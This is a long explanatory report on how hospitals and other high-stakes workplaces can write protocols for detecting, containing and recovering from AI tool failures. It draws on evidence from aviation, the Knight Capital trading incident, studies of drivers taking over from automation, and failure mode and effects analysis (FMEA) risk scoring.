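# Human response protocols for AI failures in high-stakes professional work

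## What a response protocol is and how AI systems fail at work

Clinicians, pilots, traders and lawyers now do part of their work with artificial intelligence (AI) software that drafts notes, reads scans, ranks cases by urgency or places orders. These systems sometimes fail by giving wrong output, taking a wrong action, working less well than before or stopping altogether. A response protocol is a written and rehearsed set of triggers, actions, roles and restart conditions for dealing with such a failure. Staff who have no protocol must work out a response during the failure.

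The problem predates AI, and much of the relevant evidence comes from airlines and nuclear plants, which have trained people for decades to take over from automatic controls. It has become pressing in medicine because AI adoption there has been quick. For example, *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (Chang, 2026) reports that 24.8% of in vitro fertilization (IVF) professionals used AI in 2022 and 53.2% did in 2025.

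### From the first doubt to the restart

Imagine a hospital where an AI tool drafts the list of medicines given to each patient and their family doctor when the patient goes home. The tool reads the patient's drug charts, and a doctor checks and signs the draft. One night the vendor updates the software, and the tool starts leaving out any drug that staff prescribe on a separate chart. The drafts still look complete, but they omit warfarin, which prevents blood clots, because this hospital prescribes it on a separate chart.

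Nine days later, a pharmacist notices that a patient she knows is on warfarin is going home with a medication list that omits it. She cannot tell yet whether a doctor stopped the drug, someone made a mistake or the tool is at fault. She needs a trigger, which is an observable condition that obliges staff to start the protocol whatever they think the cause is. Without one, she would probably just add the missing drug and carry on with her work. The hospital could have set the trigger as, for example, a single high-risk drug that is on a patient's chart but missing from the draft, with no recorded decision to stop it.

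The next step is containment, the actions that keep the failure from reaching more cases. She turns the tool off for the whole hospital, or rings the person who can, and the wards hold back every list that has not yet gone out. Patients still need to go home, so staff move to the fallback, the way they work while the tool is unavailable or they do not trust it. Here doctors and pharmacists compile the lists from the charts by hand. This takes longer, so somebody has to choose which discharges can wait. Communication means telling the wards, the computer department, the vendor and the family doctors who already hold a faulty list. Hospitals can also report the failure to ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation that has opened its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors and malfunctions (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*).

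The next step is the look-back, a search for past cases that the failure may have affected. If the hospital discharges 40 patients a day and one in ten takes warfarin, the tool has produced 360 lists over the nine days, about 36 of them wrong, and someone has to find those patients and telephone them. The last step is the restart, when a person with the authority turns the tool back on after it has produced correct lists from a set of charts that includes the ones it got wrong.

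The closest real products to this tool are AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions in all six products it tested, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* cites earlier work in which omissions were the most common error. Wrong entries outnumbered omissions in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, where a scribe that also used video recorded simulated medication histories and got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, with 36 wrong entries and 10 omissions. Not every omission is dangerous. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions in 50 AI drafts, but the same item was missing from 21 of 36 notes that physicians had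 written by hand for the same cases.

The volume of output to review makes a look-back laborious. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in two months and formally evaluated 356 of them for errors.

### Why a policy or an outage plan is not enough

A general AI policy settles who owns a system and who oversees it. Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, lists the usual contents: risk assessment and ethical review before deployment, clear ownership, monitoring of performance and bias, and authority to modify, suspend or retire the system. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, calls for hospitals to have a governance committee, training,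 periodic audits and "appropriate risk-response systems". A protocol would have to supply that last item. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, the Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have both the authority and the technical means to deactivate it. A hospital could meet that requirement and still leave the pharmacist unsure whether one missing drug is reason enough to act.

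A narrative review, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, comes closer to a protocol. It recommends that services decide in advance to pause a tool after a serious error attributable to the system, an error rate above a set threshold, or a product update that nobody has validated. It also recommends a fallback workflow, a route for reporting suspected errors, and a record of each incident that includes the product version. In the warfarin case, the rule about updates would have stopped the tool on the first night, provided the vendor told the hospital about the update. The review acknowledges that the evidence it examined includes no evaluation of whether these measures reduce harm.

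A computer-outage plan also differs from a response protocol. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* recommends that outage plans cover how staff will deliver, document and communicate care when electronic systems are unavailable. Much of that also applies to the fallback in a response protocol. But staff start using an outage plan when they can see that the system is down, and stop when it comes back. An outage alone gives them no reason to doubt the system's earlier output, so they don't need to search old cases for errors or test the output before using the system again.

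### Five kinds of failure

An outage is the easiest failure to recognise. Chang points to IVF clinics that rely on cloud-based AI for urgent decisions, such as when to give the hormone injection before egg collection or when to transfer an embryo. When the connection drops, the clinic has to go back to its manual protocol, which Chang wants documented beforehand. Staff then need to be able to do the task without the AI. A general practitioner quoted in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* doubted this, saying that with the system down, "I can't diagnose", and valued pen and paper for that reason.

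In some failures, an AI system produces a single wrong output but keeps running, and most of its work is sound. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* describes how Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, asked ChatGPT for case studies on implanting a defibrillator a few days after heart surgery. It gave him realistic references to reports that called the procedure safe and effective, but a colleague searched for them and found that none existed. The colleague caught the error by checking a source that the AI had not produced. Friedman now opens the references and reads at least the abstracts.

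Some wrong outputs are obvious to the reader. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where an AI scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. Other errors would be noticed only by someone who had heard the patient, as when the video scribe in the simulated medication histories recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergy. Correcting the one case is the smaller part of the job. Staff also have to find out whether the error has happened to anyone else, because an isolated error looks exactly like the first of many.

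Gradual loss of accuracy has no clear starting point. *Human-AI collaborative generative AI for comfortable care* attributes it to a growing mismatch between the model's training data and current conditions in the clinic. The mix of patients or clinicians' habits may change, or somebody may update the health-record system without announcing it. Chang gives the example of a model that scores embryos after training on patients aged 28 to 38 and may do worse for those over 40. A clinician who looks at one output at a time will rarely notice the decline, so somebody has to count errors over weeks and compare the count with a limit. One clinician interviewed by Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, suggested continuing to audit 10% of images as a rule of thumb. The look-back is also harder than after a faulty update, because nobody has a date to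 search from.

An AI agent takes actions through software tools rather than only giving advice. Scribes are moving toward this. Shiv Rao, who runs the scribe company Abridge, says in Boston 25 News' *The doctor's AI will see you now* that its product can place prescriptions and orders for X-rays or CT scans. This is a seller's description, and it leaves unclear how much a clinician confirms before an order goes out. A doctor can delete a wrong line from a draft, but a wrong order may already have reached the pharmacy, and the patient may have taken the drug. Switching the agent off prevents new actions but doesn't cancel earlier ones. Staff therefore need to know everything the agent did, which actions they can still cancel, and who must be told about the rest. This is an inference from how orders work, as documented cases of agents failing in patient care are still hard to find.

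The last kind of failure spreads through a care pathway, the sequence of steps that takes a patient from first contact to treatment. Between August 2019 and August 2021, Macrae held 40 interviews with 35 people who worked on AI in English healthcare. About half worked in regulation or national governance, and the rest were mainly clinicians, managers and developers. They worried about what he calls failure cascades, which are problems that spread quickly through a system of care and leave few chances to intervene. Their main example was a scan-reading tool that gives results within seconds, while the patient is still in the room, when results used to take weeks. Once a clinic has reorganised its appointments around that speed, losing the tool disrupts every later step, whether the cause is a technical breakdown or the vendor closing. Another product cannot simply replace it, because each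 tool is specialised and tied to its setting.

Macrae's counterpart to the cascade is the failure isolator, a structural feature that helps people identify a failure and stops it from spreading to other parts of the system. His interviewees asked for AI with a narrow, clearly specified function and for routine audits of its performance. Several of his other findings serve the same purpose. Clinics can keep people who are able to do the task, along with low-technology ways of doing it. They can also limit AI to conditions where doctors will see the patient again in time to catch a missed diagnosis, and ensure that a human eventually reports on every image. What Macrae calls "hard" triage of X-rays removes most of this protection, because the AI takes apparently normal films off the radiologists' list and no clinician ever looks at them.

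These were the expectations of informed people interviewed before hospitals had much experience with language models. Macrae did not count cascades or test isolators. His argument is convincing mainly because the mechanism is simple. A pathway that depends on a tool's speed stops when the tool does. Staff facing such a failure need authority over more than the tool, because they may have to cancel clinics, call patients back or move work to another site.

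### Failures that give no sign

All of these failures except the outage can happen while the system is still running. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and gives no sign that its output is wrong. Khashu notes that such a system can keep influencing decisions long after it has stopped being reliable. A plan that starts when the system goes down is useless against a silent failure, because the system stays up. Even if the hospital in the warfarin case had an excellent outage plan, nobody would have opened it.

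The delay also uses up part of the time budget, the time between the start of a failure and the last moment when anyone can prevent the harm. The failure began on the night of the update, and the staff noticed it nine days later.

A system that hands over to a person only when its own confidence is low can miss some of its failures. A developer told Macrae that neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, can be "highly confident *and* wrong".

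That leaves people to catch the error, and people tend to rely on the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. A missing drug is easy to overlook because the doctor who signs the list reads what is on it, and nothing there points to the omission. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* makes the same point about omissions and adds that reviewers short of time may accept fluent text that is wrong. Reviewers are often short of time. Samir Abboud, who heads emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine, told Mint that he now checks an AI-written X-ray report in about 45 seconds, while the fastest he had ever written one himself was 75 seconds.

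Experience probably matters too. In the audit of emergency discharge notes, one draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the passage, and the least experienced left it in. One error reviewed by six doctors is weak evidence, but experiments on automation bias have studied this more systematically.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why people struggle in this role is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It begins with the designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

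Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who once controlled a plant smoothly may handle it like a beginner after a long spell of watching. Knowledge fades too, because people readily retrieve only what they use often. An operator who has to step in suddenly also has no time to learn the current state of the process, whereas operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. Because something is already wrong at that point, the job takes more skill than usual. Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. The operator is also supposed to judge whether the computer decides correctly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the plant installed the computer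 to make better decisions than the operator.

She also anticipated silent failures. An automatic controller can mask a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

This argument is about older automation, and it applies unevenly to AI in medicine. A doctor who uses an AI scribe still examines patients all day and keeps that skill. The skill that fades is the one the tool has taken over. In the warfarin case, that is compiling a medicine list from several charts, which the fallback requires staff to do. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A pharmacist who qualifies after the tool arrives belongs to the later generation. The problem seems to remain unsolved, judging by the title of a 2017 retrospective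 in an IEEE journal, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

Her paper also contains a warning for protocol writers. Operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators who were trained to follow instructions are expected to fill the gaps with their own judgement.

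## How well professionals improvise when automation fails

Most research on how well people improvise when their procedures don't cover a situation has used flight simulators, where researchers can stage the same emergency many times without risk. Nearly all the evidence involves older automation or emergencies without automation, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

### Emergencies that pilots did and did not expect

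Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots for *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, they used three emergencies that every airline pilot practises: an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle.

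All 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies came the way they do in training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots reacted more slowly, often struggled and made some critical errors. They all knew the right response, so the difficulty seems to have been recognising which emergency they had. Geven likewise argues in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its various forms, which predictable drills don't teach.

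One weakness of the experiment was that its report mentioned no check that the unfamiliar versions had surprised the pilots. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) set out to fix this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They recruited 20 airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours. Each pilot was briefed on the stall recovery procedure that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends, then practised recovering from eight upsets in a simulator. Four of these were stalls, and the pilots repeated the last one until they got it right.

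Each pilot then flew an identical stall twice, half of them in one order and half in the other. In the expected version, the researchers told the pilot that a stall would come as the aircraft crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, the pilot believed that the stall exercises were over and that the task was now to judge illusions of orientation. The stall began while he was looking away from his instruments to rate how sick he felt. Landman and colleagues scored each recovery against four parts of the procedure:

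| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down soon enough and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim control to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The average time to the first response rose from 2.02 to 4.12 seconds, partly because the pilots were distracted and looking elsewhere. No pilot met more criteria when surprised, though six met the same number both times.

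All 20 pilots recovered the aircraft, however, and the surprised pilots lost only about 190 feet more altitude than the others. Landman and colleagues judged their overall performance adequate. They also noted that several pilots fell short even when they expected the stall, so the practice session had not made them fully proficient, and more training might have protected them. An FAA study, *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, found that fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the briefed procedure when a stall surprised them. The study did not include an expected stall for comparison, so it cannot show how much surprise contributed.

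These results are mixed evidence on whether a hospital can rely on improvisation. Skilled people who follow only part of a procedure may still get a good result if the situation leaves them some margin for error. But the pilots had practised the right response earlier in the same session, while a pharmacist who faces a failing AI tool for the first time has no such response to remember.

### What acute stress does to performance

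*Startle Effect Management* (2018), a Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) report for the European Aviation Safety Agency, distinguishes startle from surprise. Startle is a reflex set off by something sudden and intense, such as a bang. The reflex lasts up to about 1.5 seconds, but it can disrupt a simple task for up to 3 seconds and a complex movement for up to 10. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, so the absence of something can also cause it. It usually lasts longer than startle because it continues until they revise their understanding of the situation.

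Most AI failures make no noise, so surprise is more relevant than startle. Landman and colleagues describe recovery from surprise as reframing, in which a person has to give up one account of what is happening and find another before a learned procedure comes to mind. One of their pilots said that he had a different mental image of the task ahead and "had to switch". Reframing takes effort, and stress makes it harder. According to NLR's review, stress narrows attention and impairs working memory and problem solving, all of which improvisation requires.

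Well-practised actions hold up better than improvised ones. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025 about their work and AI. Nine rejected the idea that people rise to the occasion in a crisis. One said "we all fall to the level of our training" and warned that working from instinct leads to mistakes. Clinicians also described tunnel vision, concentrating on urgent treatment and missing other information about the patient.

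Interviews record what people believe about their own performance, and almost half of this group held the basic qualification, with an average of 2.4 years' experience. But Hou and colleagues also cite a simulation by Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues that measured the effect of stress on performance. Paramedics treating a simulated cardiac patient under high stress still carried out the well-rehearsed steps on the checklist, but their overall ratings fell, they communicated less well, and they remembered less about the case afterwards.

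That pattern matters for an AI failure because the follow-up depends heavily on communication and memory. Someone has to warn other wards, and the look-back needs an accurate account of what staff did and when. A team that has just improvised its response under pressure is a poor source for that account unless someone took notes at the time.

Hou and colleagues explain that stress can sharpen attention and movement when people judge that they have the resources to cope, but tends to harm memory and organisation when they judge that they do not. A familiar protocol could plausibly make people more likely to judge that they can cope, but the paramedic simulation did not test this.

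### Surgical teams with and without written aids

If stress damages memory, a written list of steps should help. *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested this with 17 operating-room teams from three American hospitals. The teams handled 106 crises, such as massive bleeding and cardiac arrest, in a simulated operating room. Each team had checklists available for a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the other half.

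The teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. After adjustment for hospital, scenario, learning and fatigue, the risk of missing a step was 72% lower with the checklists. Every team did better with them. Of the participants, 97% said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

This trial is the best controlled evidence that trained clinicians leave out important steps when they work from memory in a crisis. The teams had learned how to treat these conditions and were trying to recall their training, so the trial does not measure pure improvisation. The researchers also chose crises for which good checklists existed, so a team that picks up the wrong checklist, or faces a failure that no checklist describes, may gain much less. Because the trial counted missed steps in a simulator, it cannot show how many patients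 would have lived.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airline accidents show what can happen when designers rely on an untested assumption about how people will respond. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which followed fixed rules and was not AI. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents the sensor reading was wrong.

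According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. It also assumed that they would pull back on the control column and use the trim switches to reduce the force on the column. If the movement persisted, they would perform the memory items for a runaway stabiliser, the actions that pilots must carry out before opening any document. The last of these actions is to use two switches that cut off electrical power to the stabiliser motor.

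Boeing had checked the assumption in a simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move but did not reproduce the sensor fault that would make it move in service, so the test pilots had only one symptom to deal with.

The accident crews had to deal with several alerts. Just after take-off, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Warnings about unreliable airspeed and altitude followed, which have their own procedures. MCAS began to act only after the crew had retracted the wing flaps. It stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and started again a few seconds later, so it did not look like a stabiliser running continuously.

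Three crews met this combination, and each responded differently. The day before the first accident, a different Lion Air crew on the same aircraft eventually used the cut-off switches and completed the flight. The crew on the accident flight repeatedly pushed the nose back up with the trim switches but never cut the power. By the time of the Ethiopian accident, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but then could not move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

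The NTSB concluded that these responses did not match the assumptions in the safety assessment. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in the announcement that the report does not analyse the pilots' actions, so it is not a verdict on their skill. The report shows that a response that seems obvious when a fault occurs alone can be hard to find among other alarms. The Ethiopian flight also shows that sending crews an instruction after one accident may not be enough to prevent another.

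A vendor's safety case may rest on a similar assumption, that a clinician will notice and correct a wrong output. A hospital can ask whether anyone tested this on clinicians who had other patients and alarms to attend to and no warning that an error was coming.

### Knight Capital's improvised repair

Knight Capital was an American broker whose software split clients' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, that software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The sequence of events appears in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

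In the days before, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that routed its orders. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a software flag that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. A change in 2005 had also disconnected Power Peg from the counter that tracked when an order was complete. On the missed server, an order carrying the flag would therefore start Power Peg, which would keep sending new orders even after the original order was complete.

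Advisor.ca, a Canadian finance site, reports that before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails identifying an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them, so this report counts them as a signal without a trigger.

When trading began, the eighth server flooded the market with orders. Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. The new code was an obvious suspect, so they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This returned those servers to the old code, and because incoming orders still carried the flag, Power Peg started on those servers too. The SEC found that the removal had made the problem worse.

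By the end, Knight had traded more than 397 million shares and built up several billion dollars in unwanted positions. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the software ran. It also paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to an SEC press release (2013).

The repair was a reasonable guess, since undoing an update often works when software fails just after it. It was dangerous because the staff acted on an unconfirmed diagnosis while the system was still live. Cutting the router off from the exchanges would have contained the failure even if no one knew its cause. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and that it had relied mainly on its technology team to solve the problem during live trading.

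One case cannot show how often improvised repairs backfire. Firms whose quick fixes work do not become the subject of an SEC order, and the order does not separate the loss caused by the original fault from the loss caused by the repair. But the mechanism also applies to AI systems. A hospital that goes back to the previous version of an AI tool without checking that it still works with the current records system is making the same kind of guess.

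### How long people take to resume control

Measurements of how long drivers take to resume control from automation vary widely. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Studies with longer average times also had more variation between drivers.

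An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive an automated car in a simulator at motorway speed and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds (range 2 to 26) when the drivers had only been watching the road, and about 6.1 seconds (range 3 to 21) when they had been reading. A time budget set at the median would be too short for half of the drivers. Some of the slow drivers were presumably taking their time because nothing was urgent, so these figures describe an unhurried takeover better than an emergency.

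People can also take control before they are able to use it well. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over.

These people were all ordinary drivers doing a task that takes seconds, so the numbers do not carry over to a hospital ward, though the spread probably does. A hospital that times a fallback with its most experienced pharmacist on a quiet afternoon learns little about how long a newcomer will need at night. It should plan for the slow end of the range and measure the time until the work is going properly, not just until someone picks up a paper chart.

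### When experts do well without a plan

Experts sometimes handle unfamiliar emergencies very well. The psychologist Gary Klein based his account of this on interviews with fire commanders. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco asked 26 experienced commanders about difficult incidents and identified 156 decision points. At about 80% of these, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and acted on that. Commanders rarely compared options.

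Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. The expert recognizes the kind of situation from a few cues, which gives them an idea of what should happen next, which signs to watch, what is achievable and what people usually do. They then imagine carrying out the usual action in this setting. If it seems likely to work, they do it. If they foresee a problem, they change the plan or move to the next one that comes to mind. When events do not go as expected, they reconsider what kind of situation it is. The process is quick because the expert considers one option at a time and looks for one that will work rather than the best one.

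If this is right, a rigid protocol could slow down the people who need it least. The model also helps explain successes such as the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) adds that automation makes the gaps Bainbridge saw in written procedures harder to close, because it multiplies the possible states of the aircraft.

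But Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition can be trusted only under two conditions. The setting must offer cues that reliably indicate what is going on, and people must have had long practice at reading them, with feedback quick and clear enough to learn from. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

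AI failures vary in whether they give professionals the cues, practice and feedback that help them improvise. An outage is a familiar cue, and staff who used to do the task by hand have had practice. A discharge list that omits warfarin gives no cue unless the reader knows the patient. Practice with such errors is scarce, because a pharmacist may see thousands of correct drafts and only one faulty update, and the next update may fail in another way. Feedback is also slow. In the warfarin example, the doctors who signed faulty lists went nine days without hearing that anything was wrong, and a patient who had a clot would probably have gone to a different department.

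An experienced anaesthetist whose AI monitor has stopped predicting falls in blood pressure can still recognise the signs and treat them, because she has seen hundreds of patients whose pressure was dropping. Klein's model gives good reason to trust her in this. But even an excellent clinician has no comparable experience to help her judge whether the monitor is also failing in the next theatre, whether it gave wrong predictions earlier in the day, or whether she should have it switched off everywhere.

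Two findings from aviation support this caution. In a study described in NLR's review, Janeen Kochan exposed pilots to unexpected aerodynamic events in a Learjet used as a flying simulator. Greater knowledge of flying did not significantly help them cope, but good general judgement did, even in pilots with less expertise. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, 2014) found that pilots who used automation kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well. How well they kept the mental skills of manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they had stayed engaged while the automation flew. This refines Bainbridge's warning that skill fades. A clinician may still be able to perform a task manually but struggle to work out what is going on, which is the skill improvisation most requires.

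### Experiments on AI failure itself

No published experiment seems to have tested what professionals improvise after an AI system they depend on has visibly failed. Studies of clinicians and AI more often measure whether people notice a wrong suggestion, a step that comes before improvising.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest medical experiment. In it, 35 surgeons, physicians and other senior clinicians from six American health organisations worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support, in some they had a summary of the patient's information, and in others they had a summary with a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI to control its output, and some of its recommendations were wrong.

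The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone made no clear difference. This suggests that losing such a tool would make some decisions worse, even for experienced people. The result probably understates the loss in a real outage, because the clinicians had not spent months getting used to the tool and never lost it halfway through a case. They also did not have to decide whether to switch it off, or work out which earlier patients it had misjudged.

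Research on older automation comes closer in one respect, because the equipment actually breaks. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites Beringer and Howard (1999), who exposed pilots to automation malfunctions in flight. The pilots reacted slowly and sometimes in ways that could make them lose altitude or become disoriented. But each pilot had only one aircraft to save. None of these experiments tested the situation of a clinician with a failing AI tool, who may also have to protect patients on other wards.

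## Deciding which failures need a written response

A hospital may not want its staff to improvise when an AI tool fails, but it can't write a protocol for every possible failure. It can decide which failures need one in five steps. It lists its AI tools and the decisions they affect, lists how each tool can fail, judges how serious each failure would be and how easily staff would notice it, works out how much time they would have to respond, and then picks a form of response they can carry out in that time. The steps come from engineering, patient safety and nuclear power, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on AI tools.

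### Finding the tools

Hospitals often acquire AI through products they already own. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written by a coalition of American healthcare organisations and companies, describes medical devices that gained AI through a software update and record systems whose AI features were switched on, in both cases without anyone assessing the risk. To find such AI, the guide suggests that IT staff watch network traffic for calls to known AI services, search the software inventory for AI packages, and compare the hospital's devices with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of AI-enabled devices.

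These searches find software but don't show what decisions people use it for, so someone has to ask the staff. In the warfarin example, an inventory entry that reads "drafts medication lists" would leave out the family doctor who prescribes from the list and the patient who follows it when taking tablets.

The guide covers only products from outside vendors, not AI that a hospital builds itself or tools that staff use for their own productivity, although its sample policy calls for periodic searches for unapproved use. An inventory for response protocols should include both, because a wrong dose from a chatbot on a doctor's phone can hurt a patient as badly as one from a vendor's product.

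The guide then sorts tools into four levels of impact. Word prediction is low, and decision support that leaves the final decision to a clinician is medium. Automated dose recommendations and AI triage are high, and AI-controlled ventilators are critical. Every tool needs a downtime plan, and for high and critical tools the hospital must also have tested its fallback. A hospital can use these levels to decide which tools to examine first, but it still has to decide which failures need a protocol, because one tool can fail in several ways, some much more urgent than others.

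### Listing the failures

Hospitals borrowed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) from the aerospace and car industries. A team of people who know the work charts its steps and asks what could go wrong at each one, why, and with what effect. The team then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means that staff would probably miss the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

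*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI. The failures it covers include changes to the interface between two programs, models that misjudge their own confidence, and human problems such as automation bias and weak control over changes. The analysis pairs each failure with causes, observable signals and controls. The signals are probably the most useful part for a protocol, because staff might be able to see them.

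An FMEA team can miss common failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two teams' lists of possible failures with three years of incident reports. The teams, in English teaching hospitals, had analysed the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of a kind that the teams had not listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. Omissions seem to be easy to overlook in a planning meeting, as they are on a discharge list.

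A team needs records of real failures as well as its own experience. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, 2026) proposes a blame-free review of individual AI failures that records what exposed the weakness, how the error arose, how it affected care and what the hospital will change. Two clinicians classified five cases this way and agreed on every point. The cases were illustrations, so it is unclear how well the method would work on messier ones.

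### Why the multiplied score can mislead

FMEA scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how much worse one is than another. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats them as if they measured amounts.

Shebl and colleagues show the problems with scoring a failure by multiplying its severity, probability and detectability. A failure with severity 3, probability 8 and detectability 8 scores 192. So does one with severity 8, probability 3 and detectability 8, although the first may be a frequent nuisance and the second a rare but serious injury. Adding one point of severity raises the first score by 64 and the second by 24. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible scores, so the gap between two scores means very little.

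Multiplying scores can rank a more severe failure below a less severe one. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British team analysed radiotherapy for lung cancer. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily had a severity of 5 and scored 400 (5 × 8 × 10). Overriding a failed dose check had a severity of 9 but ranked lower, with a score of 360 (9 × 4 × 10).

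The result also depends on who does the scoring. For half of the 34 failures on the British team's first list, individual ratings differed by more than five points on at least one scale. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest score from any one rater was 320, while the highest average across raters was 207. Teams also use different cut-offs for high risk. Those in *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of children's hospital care, include 65, 150 and 212.5, partly because the scales differ. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* used 100, partly to keep the list manageable. Despite these differences, *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* describes the comparison it makes by multiplying scores as objective.

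Adding ordinal scores has a similar weakness. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers an alternative method that rates a tool from 0 to 3 on five dimensions and adds the ratings. A tool with the worst rating for patient safety and zeros elsewhere totals 3, which counts as low impact. The guide corrects for this by letting the written definitions override the total if they put the tool at a higher level.

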